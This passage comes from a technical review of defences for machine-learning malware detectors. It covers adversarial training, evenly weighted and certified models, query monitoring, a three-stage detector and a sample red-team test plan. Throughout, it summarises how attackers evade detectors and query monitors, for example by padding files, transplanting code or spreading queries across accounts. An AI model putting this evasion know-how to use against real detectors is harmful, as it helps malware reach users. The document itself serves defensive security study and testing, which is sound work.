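Training on Replicant's examples protected detectors against both attacks, probably because the agent tries many different combinations while it learns. The greedy attack keeps reusing a few effective additions, so detectors trained on its examples remain vulnerable to others. Results varied widely between models, though. After hardening with Replicant, the random forest lost only 1.5 points of F1 in the first month, and the two attacks evaded it 1.9% and 3.7% of the time. Transplantation still evaded one neural network, HCC, 51.2% of the time.

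The protection depended heavily on the pieces of code used in training. When McFadden and colleagues repeated the hardening with only half of the available pieces, an attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one who had all the pieces succeeded 91.3% of the time. A monotonic detector doesn't have this weakness, because its proof covers new code as long as adding it can't lower a feature's value.

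Hardening also weakens when a vendor updates the detector. Attackers trained against the original detectors had an average success rate of 19.4% against hardened detectors updated monthly on ordinary apps, compared with 0.1% against hardened detectors that weren't updated. Adding fresh attacked examples to each update reduced the rate to 0.6% while keeping nearly all the benefit of the updates. The attackers never adapted to the updated detectors, so a real opponent might do better.

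All of these rates are based on the calculated effect of each added piece on the features. Most of the apps that Scano and colleagues built with the published transplantation software failed, so the rates may overstate how often a criminal would get working malware.

Adversarial training can also take too long to be practical. Ponte and colleagues left it out of EXE-Bench because the fastest published method for networks that read raw bytes had taken 5.7 days to make three passes over fewer than 300,000 programs, and their own training set was about twice as large.

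### Evenly weighted linear models

Spreading a linear model's weight evenly across features forces an attacker to change more of them. Demontis and others proposed Sec-SVM based on this idea in 2017, and McFadden and colleagues included it among their seven detectors. The table compares Sec-SVM with the ordinary linear model when the attacker has a similar substitute model and can query the target 20 times.

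| Attack | Evaded ordinary linear model | Evaded Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Random additions | 74.2% | 54.3% |
| AdvDroidZero | 73.5% | 53.6% |
| EvadeDroid | 84.0% | 73.5% |
| Transplantation | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Replicant | 99.1% | 98.2% |

Evenly distributed feature weights protected well against random additions and two weaker searches, but barely at all against the two strongest attacks. This fits Pierazzi and colleagues' finding that transplanting one piece of code can change many features at once. Herzog and colleagues found the same limit when a white-box attack that could add up to 100 pieces evaded both models every time.

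Evenly distributed weights slow down unskilled attackers with only a modest loss of accuracy. They lowered F1 by 3.0 points in the first month in the tests by McFadden and colleagues, and by 3.6 points over 30 months in those by Herzog and colleagues.

Detectors built to resist manipulation add little robustness beyond what good adversarial training provides. The Replicant attack agent evaded Sec-SVM 8.9% of the time and the ordinary linear model 9.8% after both had been hardened with Replicant, but Sec-SVM's first-month F1 score fell to 60.8, compared with 73.7 for the ordinary model. Sec-SVM's more even feature weights helped much more when the defender had trained only on transplantation attacks, as Replicant then evaded the ordinary model 99.9% of the time and Sec-SVM 48.4%.

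### Certified networks in practice

A certificate guarantees that small edits won't change a verdict, but making a network certifiable also changes its behavior in other ways. The table shows these effects in EXE-Bench by comparing each of its four byte-reading networks with the certifiable version, which splits a file into fixed-size chunks and takes a vote. The overall score averages F1, robustness, drift and speed.

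| Network | F1 | Robustness | Drift | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBDnn | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.79 → 0.58 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.80 |
| MalConv | 0.99 → 0.94 | 0.18 → 0.11 | 0.52 → 0.45 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.06 → 0.15 | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| AvastConv | 0.78 → 0.95 | 0.01 → 0.19 | 0.03 → 0.54 | 0.45 → 0.67 |

Certification hurt BBDnn and MalConv, made little overall difference to NGramConv, and greatly improved AvastConv. AvastConv had the most room to improve, since its original version did badly even on ordinary files. Part of its gain may come from longer training, because Ponte and colleagues stopped training the certified networks after ten rounds without improvement and the originals after five. The F1 scores also aren't fully comparable, because the original networks used a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, while the certified ones used a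 simple majority vote.

The robustness losses are probably larger than they look, because the certified networks were tested only against attacks transferred from other models. A certified network can also meet its guarantee for a hundred changed bytes and still score badly on this benchmark, where the score depends mostly on much larger changes.

Computing time differs greatly between the methods. EXE-Bench scores speed as $e^{-t}$, where $t$ is the average time per file in seconds. BBDnn scores 0.98, or about 0.02 seconds per file, and its fixed-size-chunk version is just as fast. The version that uses random deletion scores 0.05, or about three seconds per file. It classified 100 random copies of each file, and computing a certificate would require about 4,000 copies.

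Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, proposed a defence that needs less computation but has no certificate. It rounds features more coarsely when the model is unsure and gives more weight to a second model. It took 1.76 times as long as an undefended network, and attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time, compared with 28.6% after adversarial training. The attacks changed feature values and didn't produce working malware. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi suggest that the defence did well against one gradient attack because rounding disrupted the gradient. Disrupted gradients had made seven image defences look stronger than they were, so this defence still needs to be tested against an attack that doesn't use gradients.

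## Choices outside the model and how to test them

Most detectors built to resist manipulation are worse at catching ordinary malware or need constant upkeep. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies shouldn't accept these drawbacks yet, because they can manage much of the risk by changing the system around the model.

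### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues first compare the errors of an ordinary model and a robust version. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy the robust version loses, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust one is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors count equally, the robust model is better only when $z<Ap$. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust version must be more than 94.05% accurate.

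The result changes a great deal if a missed attack costs more than an ordinary error. If it costs $k$ times as much, the same comparison gives

$$z < \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}.$$

With $k=10$, the robust model can lose about 8.7 points and still be worth using. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs may differ by orders of magnitude in fraud, and also note that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. But some robust models lose almost no performance. For example, adversarial training left the AUC of Gimenez and colleagues' tree ensembles intact.

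The attack rate $p$ is hard to know, and it can rise quickly once criminals find a method that works. Raff and colleagues recommend having experts check a random sample of the model's decisions. If the experts check 3,000 decisions and find no attacks, then by the rule of three $p$ is 0.1% or less with 95% confidence, provided they would recognise an attack.

The argument also depends on most attacks being unlikely. Raff and colleagues consider white-box attacks impractical because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, someone inside a hospital's network could change a patient's record instead of the scan. They also consider poisoning unrealistic and think the theft of models or data can be solved by other means, which leaves evasion with limited knowledge as the realistic threat. These ratings rest largely on their own judgement.

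Newer evidence counts against some of them. Yang and colleagues poisoned detectors without any knowledge of them, at least in a controlled test. For evasion, Raff and colleagues cite success rates of 33% or lower when the attacker has imperfect knowledge, but Replicant succeeded more than twice as often, even with substitutes trained on different data. McFadden and colleagues found that reusing the agent's learned policy against a new detector worked 82% more often than reusing files that had already evaded the substitute.

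The last part of the argument is that measures outside machine learning are often better value. In one of the eight case studies, criminals in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. If the office had registered people in person and given them a cryptographic key, it would have relied much less on the face-matching model.

That reasoning fails when the model is the only check an attacker has to pass. Raff and colleagues call robust methods one of the only viable options for Cylance, since anyone could buy the product and take it apart. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. These exceptions apply to much of cybersecurity, because many vendors sell detectors to the public. Hoffman (2021) notes in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* that a Chinese military unit has bought foreign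 antivirus products, probably to look for ways around them.

### Interrupting an attack

An attack usually takes several steps, and a defender can try to block any of them.

| Measure | Step it interrupts | How an attacker might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Return a verdict without a score | Learning which change helped | Search with verdicts alone |
| Limit and monitor queries | Testing many versions | Use several accounts or an offline copy |
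| Run several detectors in sequence | Getting a file through after one wrong verdict | Find a change that fools every stage |
| Check new training data | Poisoning the next model | Submit files that already have false labels |
| Set fallback rules | Exploiting a crash or an uncertain result | Trigger the fallback until staff relax it |
| Have people review costly actions | Turning a wrong verdict into damage | Flood the reviewers |

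Hiding scores slows an attacker down, but Replicant worked without them. Query limits would have to be very strict. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026) needed about 67 queries per malware sample to find the bytes that decided an antivirus verdict, and most of the products it evaluated had no strict limit. A cap of 50 queries would interrupt that search but wouldn't stop Scano and colleagues, who limited themselves to ten queries against the antivirus engines on VirusTotal and found that major engines missed most of their altered apps.

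Monitoring looks for suspicious sequences of queries instead of only counting them. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) analysed up to 10,000 recent queries from all users together, so opening extra accounts would not hide an attack. It combined several signs of an attack, such as queries that share unusually many features. An attack that used only the detectors' verdicts evaded malware detectors more than 70% of the time on average without the monitor, but at most about 18% of the time with it. The monitor detected attacks after two to seven queries. Earlier monitors, designed mainly for other kinds of data, let most attacks through.

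Rashid and Such also tried an attack designed around how the monitor worked, and it gained little. That is encouraging, but they designed both the attack and the monitor, and they changed feature values instead of working programs. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) adapted attacks to four other monitors, and these attacks did much better than the standard ones. A monitor can also be too slow. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) identified attacks on image models within 20 to 45 queries on average, which would be too late against an attack that needs ten.

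More sensitive monitoring causes more false alarms. For example, a software developer who scans every new build of the same program may look much like an attacker. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off.

To protect training data, Raff and colleagues suggest keeping old versions of the data and digitally signing each file and its label, which would expose later tampering. Signing doesn't help against Yang and colleagues' attack, because the label is already false when the vendor signs it. A vendor could hold new files for a few weeks, scan them again, and compare the retrained model with the old one on trusted files before releasing the new model. Hoffman warns that when a vendor combines updates from models on many customers' networks, an intruder on one network could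 poison the model that all the others use.

Fallback rules determine what happens when part of the system fails. If the default verdict is "benign" when a file crashes the analysis software, attackers have a reason to cause crashes. A default of "malicious" creates false alarms. An email filter can hold the message for a slower check, but that is less practical for a program that someone is waiting to open.

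Human review makes most sense for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a program from thousands of computers. It would also limit the damage from poisoning that makes harmless software look malicious. Reviewing a language model's verdicts can also catch wrong judgements, which separating instructions from data doesn't prevent.

### A detector with three stages

If three detectors each missed 20% of attacks independently, only 0.8% would get past all of them. But Hoffman warns that differently trained models may learn the same misleading patterns, so their mistakes can overlap. Combining models that use different kinds of evidence should help more than combining models that use the same features.

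*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) tested OBELISK, a detector that combines several methods. It first compares a file with 236 malware signatures and a list of known harmless programs. Boosted trees then score the EMBER features of any file still unidentified. In the last stage, the program runs in an emulator and a neural network analyses its behaviour.

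The main design choice is when to end the check without running the emulator. In the standard version, the trees can end the check only by classifying a file as malicious, so every apparently harmless file also goes through the emulator. The filtered versions use a cut-off $\delta$. If the trees' estimated probability of malware is at most $\delta$, the system passes the file immediately, and if it is at least $1-\delta$, the system flags it immediately. Only files in between go to the emulator.

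Ponte and colleagues compared 37 configurations at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average, roughly ten times as long as most of the others. The configuration that trained fastest used the widest filter, with $\delta$ at about 0.037, and trained each stage only on files that earlier stages had left undecided. It still caught about 96% of malware. Versions that trained the last stage on all the available data needed more than 100 hours of preparation and training, mainly because emulating each program took about eight seconds.

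The team then altered 700 malware samples by adding harmless sections or padding, simulating attackers who knew different parts of the system. The standard version was the most robust against almost every kind of attacker, and the versions with reduced training data were the least robust. In the fastest version, an attacker could often evade the whole system by fooling only the trees. Its last stage, trained on only 3,373 behaviour reports, stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. With a narrower filter ($\delta$ of about 0.003), detection under attack was on average less than 10% below that of the standard version.

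Signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks on the standard version when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Some of the harmless material that the attacks inserted could set off a signature, and an informed attacker avoided that material. The figures may overstate how well signatures work, because the team collected the signatures in 2025 and the malware dates from 2022.

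Attacks also slowed the system down by making files larger and causing it to send more of them to the emulator. The tests left out programs that failed during processing. None of the attacks targeted the behaviour stage or used feedback from the complete system, so a more determined attacker would probably do better.

### Explanations help both sides

An analyst who sees only the label "malicious" can't tell whether the model was nearly certain or its score was barely over the threshold. In Kegelmeyer's example, a military system that identifies vehicles outputs "enemy tank". The scores behind that label could be 0.7 for the tank and zero for a bus full of schoolchildren, or 0.4 and 0.2. The operator needs to know which, but detailed scores can also help an outsider reconstruct sensitive training images.

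Attackers can use the same explanation tools as analysts. Severi and colleagues used SHAP to choose backdoor triggers, and *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (2024) describes another attack that used SHAP to evade a botnet detector. It therefore makes sense to show explanations to analysts but not to the people who submit files. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) stresses that exposure depends on who receives an explanation. It adds that some attackers can work out explanations from ordinary predictions, so withholding explanations isn't a complete defence.

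### From feasibility to priorities

A company can't defend equally well against every attack that researchers have shown to be feasible. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, propose a way to rank attacks for a particular system. Its owner fills in a questionnaire about one type of attacker, covering points such as whether that attacker can change the training data or see scores. The method multiplies the answers relevant to each attack and rescales the result to get a feasibility score $F$ between 0 and 1. It takes the attack's success rate $R$ from published studies and its impact $I$ from the questionnaire. For a purely digital attack, the risk score is

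$$S = 10\,F\,R\,I.$$

If $F=1$, $R=0.8$ and $I=0.9$, the score is 7.2. One test case was an email malware filter attacked by an outsider who could see which messages arrived. Repeatedly changing an email until it got through scored highest, at 7.48. Building the attack on a substitute model scored 6.87, and reconstructing private training data scored 6.22. These scores would make limits on feedback and repeated testing an early priority.

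Owners can also recalculate a score after adding a defence. An evasion attack on a system that ranks product reviews scored 5.98. Published results suggested that adversarial training would leave 30% of that risk, which lowers the score to 1.80 and leaves attacks that slow the system with the highest score.

The rankings are more useful for starting a discussion than for settling it. To validate them, Shapira and colleagues showed the results to system owners and three experts and asked whether they agreed. They did not compare the scores with real incidents. A language model extracted the success rates from papers, with an average accuracy of 0.8 on the 50 records that the team checked. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers and cybersecurity for only 21%. The questionnaire also has no question about how many queries an attack needs, so the score can fail to reflect the benefit of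 monitoring. The method does not cover the choice of countermeasures.

The mathematics also has problems. The rescaling gives the most feasible attack on a system a score of 1 even if every attack on that system is difficult, so scores from different systems aren't directly comparable. The printed impact formula multiplies terms of the form $1-\text{severity}$, which gives a severe impact a lower score than a mild one. The accompanying text says the opposite, so the formula is probably missing an initial "1 minus".

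### A test plan for one malware detector

Suppose a company scans email attachments with signatures, boosted trees and an emulator, and wants to add a query monitor. The numbers in this plan are examples that the company should adapt to its own risks.

A test should describe the attacker, for example a criminal group that wants to get one family of ransomware past an email filter. The group knows which features such filters usually measure and has a mailbox behind the same filter, so it can see which messages arrive. It can add material to the ransomware but doesn't have the source code. It has $5,000 and two weeks, and plans to use a substitute model to prepare files before testing them on the real filter.

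**Rank the features by the cost of changing them.**

| Feature | What the attacker must do | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| File size, text and byte proportions | Append data | Seconds |
| Number of sections or imports | Add unused ones | Minutes with existing tools |
| Presence of a suspicious import | Remove or disguise the call | Source code or skilled work |
| Encryption of many files during emulation | Delay or hide the behaviour | Repeated testing, with a risk of breaking the malware |

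The testers should retrain the trees without the features in the first row. If detection barely changes, the company can drop those features before running any attacks.

**Make the attacks progressively stronger.** The testers select 200 unrelated malicious programs that the system currently catches and try these attacks on each:

1. Add padding or use a common packing tool, without any feedback.
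2. Alter the file until it evades a substitute model, then send it once.
3. Use up to 20 verdicts from the real system to guide the changes.
4. Attack the monitor itself by spreading queries over time and several accounts, mixing in ordinary files and making successive versions look unrelated.

An attack succeeds only if the altered program passes the whole system and still encrypts files on an isolated computer. A program counts as evading detection if any of the four attacks succeeds. The testers should also make the same changes to harmless programs, to check that the defence doesn't just flag every altered file. A separate test should measure how much protection would remain if the attacker had stolen the signatures and the trees.

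The company fixes the false-positive rate of the complete system at 0.1% and checks it again after adding the monitor. Ten false alarms in 10,000 harmless files would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100 false alarms in 100,000 files, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

**The test should use later data.** The model trains on files from before July, and the testers keep its threshold unchanged when they run it on files from July to December. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* is a useful example. It tested detectors on several later months at three false-positive rates, using the same set of malware for all nine defences. The company should then retrain as it normally would and repeat the attacks, since ordinary updates weakened the hardened detectors that McFadden and colleagues tested.

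**The company decides before testing when to stop.** Suppose it will accept an evasion rate below 5%. The system passes if the attackers evade it with at most four of the 200 programs, a result that would occur only about 2.6% of the time if the true rate were 5%. Testing can end at the fifth successful evasion, because the system can no longer pass, but the testers may not add more programs after a narrow failure. The testers get four weeks to develop the attack on the monitor, and the report states that limit. A pass expires when the company retrains the model or changes a stage, or when someone publishes a stronger attack.
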